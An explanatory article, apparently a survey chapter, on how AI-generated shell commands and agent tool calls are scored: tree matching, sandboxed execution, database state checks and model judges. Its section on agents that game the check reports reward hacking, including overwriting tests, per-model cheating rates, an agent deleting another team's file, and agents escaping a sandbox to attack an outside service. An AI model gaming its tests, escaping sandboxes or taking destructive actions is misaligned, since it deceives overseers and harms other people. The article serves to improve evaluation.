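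These figures measure disagreement between two programs, so they don't show exactly how often either one is wrong. The Switchcraft team checked its matcher with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and a model judge, but doesn't report an error rate against human judgements. Some of the matcher's new rules could make it accept incorrect calls. It ignores the order of items in simple lists, which is right for a set of labels but wrong for the stops on a delivery route. It also accepts two multi-word strings if their embeddings are similar enough, and the embeddings of "meet Anna on Monday" and "meet Anna on Tuesday" may be very similar.

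The reference answers can be wrong too. The Switchcraft team had to correct 27% of the entries in ConFETTI before using it. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 200 tasks that the model MiniMax-M2.7 had attempted in V4, the current version of Berkeley's benchmark. They disagreed with the official result on 40 of them (20%). But the paper's analysis of the failures covers multi-turn tasks, which Berkeley scores by comparing the state of a simulated system, so the 20% is not an error rate for the tree matcher.

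Earlier versions of the leaderboard also executed some calls and reported the results separately. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) gives IBM's model a structural score of 84.1% and an executed score of 86.5%. *ChatGLM* reports 59% and 70% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two checks used different test items, so these scores can't establish whether the checks agree. A model could do better on one set because its tasks were easier. Measuring agreement would require scoring the same calls both ways.

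The IBM team found that running the calls on live web services made for brittle tests, because some services were unavailable or limited the number of calls. A structural match gives the same result whether or not the service is working.

### What V4 uses structural matching for

V4 uses the tree matcher for requests a model can answer in a single turn. According to LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, these requests make up 20% of the overall score. Half of that comes from "live" tasks, which users contributed, and half from other single-turn tasks. Another 10% comes from tasks that test whether a model refrains from calling a function when none is suitable. Multi-turn tasks make up 30%, and web search and memory tasks make up the remaining 40%.

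A model can therefore get a high structural score and a much lower score on longer tasks. On the April 2026 leaderboard, one version of Grok 4.1 Fast scored 88% on the non-live single-turn tasks and 59% on the multi-turn tasks. The single-turn tasks are also easier, so the gap isn't evidence that the matcher is too lenient.

*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) describes tree matching as the typical way to evaluate function calls. Kutschka and Geiger tested whether models could work with tool descriptions in TOON, a more compact format than the usual JSON. With TOON descriptions, Mistral-Small-24B's score on Berkeley's non-live tasks fell from 89% to 53%, although it still wrote its calls in JSON. The same change raised its score on another tool-call benchmark by 13 percentage points. They suspect that unfamiliarity with TOON hurts smaller models under Berkeley's strict matching.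 The score alone can't distinguish calls that would have done the wrong thing from calls that would have worked but didn't match.

### Unlisted answers and different routes

A matcher that checks every value usually rejects a near miss, however little the text differs. Most of its remaining errors are probably correct calls that it rejects. Across the five datasets, the Switchcraft matcher accepted 79,446 calls that Berkeley's rejected, while the reverse happened only 470 times.

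Annotators can easily prevent some of these false rejects by listing every acceptable value, such as both "Illinois" and "IL" for a state. But if the tool sends an email, the `message` parameter could have thousands of suitable values, too many to list.

Different commands that reach the same result are harder to handle. Participants in the NLC2CMD contest suggested a smarter parser that could recognise, for example, that `find` can do the same task with `-exec` or with a pipe to another utility. Somebody would have to write the rules and the conditions for each one. Treating `-delete` and `-exec rm -f {} +` as equivalent works for ordinary files but not for empty folders, which `-delete` removes and `rm -f` doesn't.

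Sequences of tool calls have the same problem, as with the two orders of division in NESTFUL's poster task. A model may also make a call that fails, read the error message and correct itself. In Switchcraft's runs of Berkeley's multi-turn tasks, 12% to 45% of correct turns, depending on the model, included such a recovery. A matcher that required the reference's exact sequence of calls would mark those turns wrong, even though the model left the simulated system in the right state.

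## Running the output and checking its effects

An *execution-based check* runs the candidate and inspects what it prints or changes. A command that deletes the right files passes whether it uses `-delete` or `-exec rm`, and nobody has to write a rule that treats the two as equivalent. The check can still be wrong, because it covers only one test environment and only the effects that somebody chose to record.

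### A check from start to finish

Running unknown commands on an ordinary computer is risky, so researchers run them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where a bad command shouldn't be able to damage anything outside. For Bash this is usually a *container*, which behaves like a small separate Linux machine. A program can create one quickly and delete it afterwards.

A typical check has five steps:

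1. Build an environment with the files and programs the task needs.
2. Run the reference and the candidate from identical copies of it.
3. Record what each command prints and which files it adds, changes or deletes.
4. Compare the two records.
5. Restore the starting state before the next task.

In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) built a Bash benchmark this way. They started with 1,000 commands from NL2Bash and dropped those that used unsupported programs, such as `ssh`, which logs in to another computer, and `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. Many of the remaining instructions didn't name actual files, so the researchers added names and created matching folders. They ended up with 200 tasks.

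InterCode uses git, a program that tracks versions of files, to list each command's changes and to reset the folders between tasks. If both commands added or changed the same file, the checker compares the two versions by their *hashes*. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and different files almost never have the same one.

The checker then combines three comparisons into a reward between 0 and 1:

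reward = 0.34 × *s* + 0.33 × (1 − erf(*d*)) + 0.33 × *h*

Here *s* is the similarity of the printed outputs (based on word counts, so a list in the wrong order can still score 1), and *d* is the number of file changes that only one of the two commands made. The function erf rises from 0 towards 1 and is already 0.84 when *d* is 1. The last term, *h*, is the share of changes made by both commands that have the right result, or 1 if they made no changes in common.

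Suppose the reference deletes three files and the candidate deletes the same three plus a fourth. If the printed outputs match, the reward is 0.34 + 0.05 + 0.33 = 0.72. Now suppose the user asks how many files a folder contains, and the candidate prints something irrelevant and changes nothing. Its reward is 0.66, because the reference didn't change any files either.

Averaging these rewards would be about as misleading as averaging BLEU scores. Yang and colleagues avoid this by reporting the share of tasks with a reward of exactly 1. GPT-4 passed 34% of the Bash tasks with a single command and 48.5% when it could see the result of each command and try up to ten times.

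The repeated attempts ended as soon as the reward reached 1, so the model didn't have to recognise that it had finished. GPT-3.5 passed 46.5% of the tasks under this rule, but only 20.5% with a different prompting method that let the model decide when to stop. Part of the difference may come from the check, which grades only the latest printed output. A model that finds the answer and then runs one more command can therefore fail.

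InterCode's tools also miss some effects. Git doesn't record empty folders, and the only file permission it tracks is whether a file is executable. A hash covers only a file's contents. Some tasks ask for a change of permissions. With these tools alone, a command that lets every user read a private file can look the same as one that keeps it private.

Even an identical starting state is hard to guarantee. Westenfelder and colleagues found an error in InterCode's reset script that made the folders in the two containers diverge. The checker could then reject a correct command or accept a wrong one because the reference command had started with different files.

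### A separate test for each task

*Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation* (Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin, 2024) describes an IBM platform that uses a separate handwritten test for each task, rather than comparing the candidate with a reference command's result. There are 50 tests for one-line Bash commands, 50 for longer Bash scripts and 25 for PowerShell, Microsoft's shell.

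For each test, a script copies a fresh home folder and starts a container with a time limit. A second script prepares the container if needed, for example by creating a dummy user for a task about deleting users. The platform then runs the candidate, collects information that is visible only from inside the container, such as the time zone, and lists the changed files. The candidate fails if it makes an unexpected change, misses an expected one, or prints output that lacks a required string or contains a forbidden one.

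Small details of the test script can decide the result. One model's command included `exit`, which stopped the script before it had collected its evidence, so the platform now normally runs candidate commands in a separate shell. The platform also treats error messages as a sign of failure, but some utilities, such as `dd`, send ordinary progress reports through the same channel as errors, and test writers have to allow for that.

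Running the commands exposed mistakes that are easy to miss when reading them. One request was to count the lines in all the C files in a folder. The candidate command ran `wc -l` on the files and added up every number it printed. But `wc` also prints a total when it gets several files, so the answer was twice the correct count. For another task, Vo and colleagues list five correct ways to create a 512-kilobyte file, each with a different utility. BLEU with a single reference would probably have given most of them low scores.

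The platform also rejected some commands that Vo and colleagues think should have passed. One model, asked to number the lines of a log file, wrote the result to a new file instead of the screen. Another calculated the date 90 days from now but stored it in a variable without printing it. The second rejection seems fair, since a user who asked for the date would have seen nothing. Running a command shows what it did, but someone still has to decide whether that is what the user wanted.

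### Comparing databases after tool calls

Researchers often evaluate tool calls with a *state check*, which compares the files, database or other state the calls leave behind with the expected state. NESTFUL's win rate is also based on execution, but it is computed from the final answer instead of the state.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a state check for simulated customer service. An agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to read and change a database of shop orders or flight bookings. The benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

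In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two pieces of furniture for cheaper versions. If only one is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and also wants to know both amounts. The only correct change to the database is to return the bottle and refund the customer's credit card. After the conversation, the checker passes the agent only if the database is identical to the expected one and the agent's replies contain both amounts, "54.04" and "41.64".

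The agent can look up the order before or after the customer's profile, and can make extra lookups, without affecting the result, so many different sequences of calls can pass.

This method works only if each task has one correct final database. If the instructions didn't say which card should get the refund, two equally good conversations could produce different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore revised each task until they found no more ambiguity. They ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those that the model rarely or never passed.

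A state check can also test conditions instead of requiring an identical database. If a user wants any table for two before eight o'clock, several different bookings should pass. AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, tests separately for task completion and unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). That paper's own benchmark, with up to 1,000 tasks, still requires an exact match with the final database. *Counsel* (2026) uses the retail half of τ-bench, so the original form of the check is still in use.

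### What the final state doesn't show

Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might pass without behaving correctly. If it returns the bottle before the customer confirms, the database ends up correct even though the agent broke the shop's rules.

A bigger gap is that the database comparison can't detect what an agent reads, because reading leaves the database unchanged. An agent could look up another customer's address while handling the return and even repeat it in its reply. The checker would miss this too, because it searches the reply only for the two required amounts.

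An agent can also do something harmful and then undo it. Suppose it sends 500 euros to a stranger's account, gets the money back and then makes the right transfer. The balances are correct at the end. Similarly, a shell command could copy a password file to a public folder and delete the copy a minute later.

Detecting these cases requires a log of what happened during the run. ToolSandbox, another benchmark that *When Interfaces Speak* describes, checks for intermediate milestones and for forbidden events. Like sequence matching, milestones can reject good work, since an agent that takes another valid route may never reach them. Checks for forbidden events, such as opening other customers' records, are less likely to do so, but somebody has to think of each event in advance.

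The comparison should also cover things unrelated to the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend checking files that should stay unchanged as well as those that should change, which catches an agent that completes the task but also alters something else.

### Passing by coincidence

A wrong command can produce the right final state because of what the test folder happens to contain. Suppose the request is to delete all `.txt` files, and the folder contains only `.txt` files. `rm *.txt` and `rm *` both leave it empty, so both pass the check. If the folder also contained a `.csv` file, `rm *` would delete that file too and fail.

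The request to delete files last modified more than seven days ago shows how much the folder matters. This table gives the result for three wrong commands from earlier and for a command that does nothing:

| Candidate | Only old files | Only recent files | Old and recent files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find . -delete -type f -mtime +7` | passes | fails | fails |
| `find . -type f -delete` | passes | fails | fails |
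| `find . -type f -mtime -7 -delete` | fails | fails | fails |
| does nothing | fails | passes | fails |

The folder with old and recent files catches all four. It might still miss `-mtime +8` unless it includes a file that is eight full days old, because that command differs from the reference only for files of that age.

File ages are easy to get wrong in a sandbox. The scripts that fill InterCode's folders create files with commands such as `touch` and `echo`. Unless a script also sets the dates, all the files are about the same age, so a condition like "older than seven days" selects every file or none.

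Yang and colleagues designed three folder structures with many kinds of files, including hidden files and files with special characters in their names. But each task runs in only one environment, so a wrong command can still produce the right result by coincidence. Running every task in several different folders would prevent this.

Ruiqi Zhong, Tao Yu and Dan Klein made this remedy systematic for database queries in 2020. They generated many random databases and slightly altered copies of each reference query, and kept a small set of databases on which the altered queries gave different results from the reference. The same method could work for `find`. A program could change `+7` to `-7` or `+8`, remove `-type f`, and keep adding test files until each altered command left the folder in a different state than the reference did. Some alterations, such as swapping the two conditions, don't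 change what the command does, so no test folder can tell them apart from the reference. A person would have to review the altered commands that still matched it.

### Tests that miss mistakes

Similar weaknesses have inflated scores in other code benchmarks. KernelBench tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics processors. It runs each program on random numbers, but always with the same array shapes and memory layout. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of these programs and found that the benchmark had overestimated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

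More tests help only if they cover different cases. For example, if a function should replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers alone, a program that always returns zero will pass a thousand tests whose inputs are all negative. In 2023, the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval, the set of Python exercises, about 80 times as many tests and made them more varied. Models' pass rates fell because some solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong.

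Even a small number of false accepts can change a ranking. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real software, and the projects' tests check the fixes. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents passed without a correct fix on 5.2% of the tasks. As a result, 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong.

A checker can also look for the wrong evidence. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause, and the length of the pause reveals information. The checker searched the database log for the command `SLEEP`, which causes the pause, but didn't check whether the command had run. An agent could pass by adding the word anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw had inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

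In a review of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had checks that could give the wrong result, and seven had flaws in the tasks, such as shortcuts or impossible requests.

### An agent that does nothing

Some τ-bench tasks deliberately include a request the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The expected final database is then the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

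Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the score of about 35% that GPT-4o got in the original experiments.

The check on the agent's replies has a similar weakness. For 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required answer is text copied from the database. An agent that pastes the whole database into the conversation passes these tasks too.

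GPT-4o's 35% still has some value. An agent that reads the rules and explains why the ticket can't be changed deserves to pass, and the do-nothing agent can't complete any task that needs a booking. But the state check alone can't distinguish a proper refusal from silence. The benchmark could require the agent to tell the customer that the change isn't possible. At a minimum, researchers can publish a do-nothing agent's score next to the others.

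Bash tests have the same problem when the reference command has no effect in the test folder. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce it by choosing files so that a large share of their commands would change something.

### Faulty tasks and references

An execution-based check that uses a reference command still depends on that command being right. Westenfelder and colleagues found faults in 102 of the 224 tasks in the InterCode benchmark (the original paper had 200). They also found 11 duplicates, so just over half the tasks were either faulty or duplicated.

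| Fault | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| The reference command doesn't do what the instruction asks, or doesn't run | 67 |
| The instruction is impossible or leaves out necessary information | 57 |
| The container lacks a file, program or setting | 32 |

The rows add up to more than 102 because 43 tasks had more than one fault.

Before publishing their data, Yang and colleagues submitted each reference command as if it were a candidate and confirmed that it ran without errors and got a reward of 1. This test can reveal a broken container or a bug in the scoring program, but not a reference command that does the wrong thing, because each reference is compared only with itself.

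If the reference is wrong, the check rejects a correct candidate and accepts one that makes the same mistake. InterCode's pass rates, including the 48.5% for GPT-4, are therefore hard to interpret in absolute terms. Westenfelder and colleagues repaired 82 of the faulty tasks and deleted the other 20 along with the duplicates, which left 193 tasks.

Newer benchmarks have faulty results as well, as the expert review of Berkeley's V4 found.

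### Agents that game the check

The wrong candidates described so far passed by accident. An agent can also target the check itself, for example by editing the test instead of doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, the agent could write to the same file system that held the tests. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but anyone could list and overwrite its contents without the password. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. The existence of this loophole doesn't show how often agents cheat when they have the chance.

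The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same test, including those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
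|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are too rough to rank the best models reliably. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but its plausible range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best models and the worst is far too large to be due to chance.

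These percentages cover several kinds of bad behaviour that Gray Swan counts together, so they aren't error rates for state checks. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A check that only measured free space would have passed this run, but also checking for the files that should have stayed would have caught the deletion.

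What an agent knows about the check probably also affects whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

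Hiding the tests makes it harder to write code that only satisfies them, but an agent can still find the answer somewhere else. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test is meant to represent. NIST's evaluators searched records of past runs with an automated tool, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating it found. The tool may have missed some cases, so the count could be too low. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, advises other evaluators to actively search for cheating too.

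Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated.

A sandbox therefore has to protect the tests from the agent as well as the computer from the commands. Sandboxes sometimes fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. One advantage of BLEU is that it never runs the candidate, so the candidate can't tamper with the scoring program.

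### Cost, changing services and dangerous commands

Execution-based checks need a working environment for every task, and IBM's engineers wrote all 125 of their tests by hand. Doing this for thousands of tools is hard, which is why Berkeley uses structural matching for single calls.

Environments can stop working after publication. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its tasks in the Chrome browser use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. The checker still relied on page elements that had moved or disappeared, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment when a benchmark comes out. A frozen copy gives repeatable results, but it gradually becomes less like the real service.

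Some commands print something different every time, such as the current time or a network delay. The right answer to IBM's question about the date in 90 days changes every day, so the test has to calculate it each time it runs. An easy way to find such cases is to run the reference command twice and compare the outputs. If they differ, the checker can't fairly require a candidate to match the parts that changed.

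The agent's behaviour also varies, so Yao and colleagues estimate the probability that an agent passes a task on all of *k* attempts. If it passed *c* out of *n* runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate for two attempts is 15/28, or 0.54. GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its estimated chance of passing all eight attempts was below 25%.

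Many dangerous commands can run safely inside a container. Models on the IBM platform sometimes generated commands that would delete a user account or force-delete whole folders. Vo and colleagues allow administrator commands inside the container but give the container no administrator rights on the host computer. The benchmark by Westenfelder and colleagues replaces the container when a command damages it, as the command that deleted `/dev/null` did.

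A container can't undo an email or payment that has been sent. Tests of such actions need a simulated service, like the mock shop in τ-bench, where each tool is a short Python function that changes a test database. The results depend on how closely the simulation follows the real service. If the simulated booking tool accepts `5 December 2026` and the real one doesn't, the state check will pass a call that fails for a real customer.

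## Deciding whether two results mean the same

A checker that runs both commands still has to compare their outputs, and two correct commands can print different text. The two disk-usage commands from Westenfelder and colleagues are an example. For a folder of 1,536 kilobytes, `du -s .` prints `1536` and `du -d 0 -h` prints `1.5M`, each followed by a dot for the folder. The dot is the only token the outputs share. Outputs can also differ because commands print the time in different formats, number the lines of a text or use different separators.

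Nearly identical outputs can also mean different things. `1.5G` differs from `1.5M` by one letter but describes a folder about a thousand times larger. Scoring the outputs by text overlap can therefore reintroduce the errors that running the commands was meant to avoid.

### Four ways to compare results

A checker can compare two results as exact text, by text similarity, as sets of rows or by meaning.

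| Comparison | Differences it ignores | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | none, unless the program first standardises things like spacing | rejects `1.5M` when the reference prints `1536` |
| Text similarity | any difference too small to push the score below the cut-off | accepts a long list with one wrong file |
| Sets of rows | the order of rows, and repeated rows | accepts a ranking in the wrong order |
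| Meaning | whatever the judge considers unimportant for the request | accepts a wrong result that looks plausible |

Ignoring row order works when the request is for all the customers in Rome, but not when it is for the three biggest customers in order. Ignoring duplicate rows can make two identical payments of 20 euros count as one.

Of the four methods, only a judgement of meaning can take the user's request into account, for example when deciding whether `1.5M` is acceptable in place of `1536`.

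Suppose a user asks how many customers each office has, and the reference query returns the city, country and number of customers:

```
Paris France 12
Rome Italy 7
Oslo Norway 9
```

The table gives scores for three other results on set F1, which counts whole rows, and on a BLEU variant called Google-BLEU. Google-BLEU takes the lower of precision and recall for each n-gram size from 1 to 4, then averages the four numbers.

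| Candidate's result | Answers the question? | Google-BLEU | Set F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| same rows in reverse order | yes | 0.54 | 1 |
| cities and counts, without the countries | yes | 0.23 | 0 |
| all three counts wrong | no | 0.26 | 0 |

Google-BLEU scores the result with the wrong counts higher than the one that leaves out the countries, even though the user never asked for countries. Set F1 gives both results zero because none of their rows completely match a row in the reference.

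### Three scores for the same database results

*What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far these methods disagree on real results. Cypher is a language for querying graph databases, which store things such as people and companies along with the links between them. The researchers had six models translate 2,471 English questions into Cypher and ran the queries on live databases.

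One comparison of Google-BLEU with set F1 used 1,917 pairs, each containing a candidate's result and the reference result. The pairs came from questions on which a model's first query had failed and the system had tried again, so the questions were harder than average.

Google-BLEU averaged 0.39 and set F1 averaged 0.23. Google-BLEU was higher on 65.9% of the pairs, lower on 3.1% and equal on the rest. Prokopiou and colleagues explain that wrong rows raise an overlap score when they share tokens with the right ones, as in the result with three wrong counts.

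That explanation is probably incomplete, because set F1 can be too strict. The paper counts two rows as a match only if all their field names and values are the same. A correct result would score zero if it had an extra column, or if a column were named `total` instead of `customers`. The paper doesn't separate such cases from wrong answers, so the 65.9% isn't the rate at which BLEU overrates bad results.

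When Google-BLEU was lower, it was usually because the rows were in a different order. Results with exactly the same set of rows as the reference had an average Google-BLEU of only 0.891. For these queries, counting a result as an exact match only if its BLEU score is at least 0.999 gives a match rate of 19.9%, while comparing the sets of rows gives 22.6%.

The researchers also had a language model judge whether results answered the question, and it rated 33.9% of the queries with a partial BLEU score as fully correct. Overlap is therefore too generous when results must match whole rows, since it rewards fragments of wrong rows. But it is often too harsh when they only need to answer the question, since it penalises differences in order, wording and columns that the user may not care about.

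### When the right answer is empty

Sometimes the correct result contains nothing. Recall is then zero divided by zero, so any score that uses it needs a special rule.

The benchmark in the Cypher study gives a BLEU score of 1 to any non-empty result when the reference result is empty. If a user asks which customers owe more than a million euros and none do, a query that lists every customer scores 1.

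This affected 230 of the 1,917 pairs, or 12%. A simple system that retried failed queries using only the database's error message returned something in 54 of those cases and scored 1 each time. The researchers' system, LAST-CQ, also loosened a query's conditions when the query found nothing, for example by ignoring capitalization. If the correct result is empty, loosening the conditions can replace it with a wrong result that still gets a perfect score.

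The rule also changed which system scored higher. On all the pairs, LAST-CQ scored 0.400 and the simple system 0.392, but without the pairs that had empty references, LAST-CQ scored 0.350 and the simple system 0.365.

For set F1, Prokopiou and colleagues used a stricter rule that gives 1 if both results are empty and 0 if only one is. *PIPE-Cypher* (Ranganath and Raghavendra, 2026) avoids the problem by keeping only questions whose reference query returns something. But a benchmark without empty answers can't test whether a system correctly reports that there is nothing to find. The paper uses execution accuracy and set F1 as its main scores and text overlap only for debugging.

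In Bash, empty output can also mean that a command changed files, since many commands do so without printing anything. A command that deletes old files and one that deletes recent files both print nothing, so even the stricter rule would accept one in place of the other. The checker also has to compare the changes to the files.

### Embeddings

Embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, can compare printed results as well as commands. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction.

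In the test by Westenfelder and colleagues, comparing embeddings of the outputs was more accurate overall than comparing embeddings of the commands, but it rejected slightly more of the correct alternatives. The extra rejections are plausible because two commands for reporting a folder's size are recognisably about disk usage, while their outputs, `1536` and `1.5M`, are just numbers on their own.

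Embeddings are probably least useful for near misses. Two lists of text files have similar embeddings even if one includes a file the user wanted to leave out. Jacobs and colleagues found many more errors when the wrong commands resembled real mistakes. Embedding comparison also has no access to the request, so it can't determine whether a difference in units matters.

### Judging without running anything

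A *model judge* is a language model that decides whether an output or result is correct. Some researchers give it only the code so they don't have to build a sandbox.

In *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*, Song, Lothritz and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 two pieces of code and asked it to score their similarity from 0 to 1. The published prompt is about grammatical structure, although Westenfelder and colleagues describe this as a test of functional equivalence. In one example, ChatGPT gave a score of 0.875 to two Java programs whose loops do different calculations.

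GPT-4's Bash commands had an average similarity score of 0.85, but only 49% of them gave the same result as the reference when run. The scores also changed by about 0.19 on average when Song and colleagues rescored the same pairs, enough to move many pairs across a cut-off.

The judge was still better than BLEU at ranking three systems that write SQL database queries:

| System | Queries with the right result | GPT-4 similarity | BLEU |
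|---|---|---|---|
| RESDSQL | 78% | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 65% | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| nsql-6B | 55% | 0.93 | 0.45 |

GPT-4's scores put the systems in the right order, though only just, while BLEU reversed it completely.

*CodeSift* (Aggarwal, Paulovicks and colleagues, 2024), a method from IBM, evaluates scripts without a reference command. A model first describes in English what a script does. The same model then checks whether the behavior described would achieve the task and whether the description differs from the task in any way. The script passes only if the model finds that the task is achieved and finds no differences.

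On 1,000 Bash scripts, the best version agreed with execution tests 67% of the time, and about 27% of the scripts it accepted failed the tests. One task was to copy text files from `dir1` to `dir2`, both in the current directory. The script was:

`cp -r /dir1/*.txt /dir2`

The slashes before the folder names make Linux look for the folders at the top of the file system. The English description included the slashes, but the judge still approved the script.

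CodeSift can catch some faults that tests miss. One Python task forbade recursion (a function calling itself). The solution used recursion but passed its tests, which checked only the answer. CodeSift's judge rejected it. But the judge also rejected a correct formula for the area of a triangle because the description wrongly called the shape a rectangle. Westenfelder and colleagues object that translating Bash into English accurately is as hard as the task the method is meant to check.

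*LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin, 2025) compares the description with the request in both directions. The first check looks for steps in the request that the command misses, and the second looks for steps in the command that the request didn't ask for. In principle, the second check should catch the command that removes the empty folders and then deletes `/dev/null`. The paper reports up to 8% better accuracy than an earlier judging method, measured against execution results.

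Feedback from their judges also helped with repairs, raising GPT-4o's success rate on 50 system administration tasks from 72% to 82%. On another 50 tasks, though, Llama-3.3-70B did slightly worse with the separate judge's feedback than when it reviewed its own work.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to judge, without running the code, whether 2,686 Java and Python functions were correct, and then compared the answers with test results. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it called half of the incorrect functions correct. Newer models are probably better at this, though small errors may still be hard for them to detect. In *Semantic vs Structural Signals*, larger judge models did well on model-written code but failed to distinguish correct solutions from copies made wrong by a minimal change.

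### Judges that see the results

A judge that sees the printed output doesn't have to predict it. Westenfelder and colleagues gave a model the task, the reference and the candidate, and asked it to answer true or false. They then repeated the test with both commands' outputs included. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 5% of the correct alternatives without the outputs and 74% with them, but it also accepted more wrong commands, and its precision fell from 1.00 to 0.88. GPT-4 with outputs was 95% accurate, but most of the wrong commands in the test were unrelated to the task.

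The Cypher study is a harder test because its wrong answers came from real attempts at the question. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, both queries and up to 500 characters of each result, and rated the candidate correct, partly correct or incorrect. Any mistake after the first 500 characters of a result was therefore hidden from the judge.

One of the researchers then labelled 122 results without seeing the judge's ratings. The table shows how the two sets of ratings compare.

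| Human's rating | Judge: correct | Judge: partly correct | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 18 | 3 |
| Partly correct | 4 | 17 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 15 | 26 |

The judge rated 74.6% of the results at least partly correct, compared with 65.6% for the human. Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that the judge overestimates correctness by nine percentage points and that its figure of 88.2% for the whole study is probably about ten points too high.

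But the judge was stricter than the human about full correctness. It rated 41 results fully correct (34%), while the human rated 57 fully correct (47%). Which errors are most common therefore depends on what counts as a pass. If partly correct results pass, the judge accepts 16 of the 42 results that the human rated incorrect. If only fully correct results pass, it accepts just 5 of the 65 that the human rated lower, but rejects 21 of the 57 that the human rated fully correct. The 33.9% figure for how many queries with partial BLEU were fully correct may therefore be too low.

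These findings rely on one annotator and 122 results from two models, so the direction of the errors is more reliable than their size. A second model is no substitute for the human annotator, because two models can easily share the same mistake. GPT-4o agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 82% of a separate sample of 500 results, using all three ratings, while the human agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 65% of the 122, though the samples were different.

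Other judges are too strict. Ranganath and Raghavendra used a model to approve questions and queries for their benchmark, after automatic checks had confirmed that the queries ran. In a sample of 80 that people also checked, the judge accepted no bad examples but rejected about 29% of the good ones. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) found that judges tended to score programs too low but ranked them reasonably well. A nine-point correction that suits one judge therefore won't necessarily suit another.

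### Judges of tool calls and agent runs

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on sequences of tool calls. Each judge rated four aspects of a sequence, such as the choice of tools and their order, as 0, 0.5 or 1. A program rated the same aspects by comparing the calls with a reference. Without a reference, the judges' alignment with the program was between 77% and 82% on the hardest requests, which were deliberately vague.

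Alignment here is 100% minus the average gap between the two ratings, so it isn't the share of correct decisions. A judge that always gave a rating of 0.5 would score at least 50%.

Showing the judges the reference lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suspect that these models relied too heavily on the reference. Another possible explanation is that the program checks the names of arguments but not their values, so it would give full marks to the bank transfer with the two accounts swapped. The reference makes the swap easier to detect, and a judge that correctly lowered its rating because of the swap would lose alignment.

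The researchers compared the program with human ratings on 120 records and found 93% agreement. But GPT-OSS-120B was the judge that agreed best with people, while QwQ-32B agreed best with the program.

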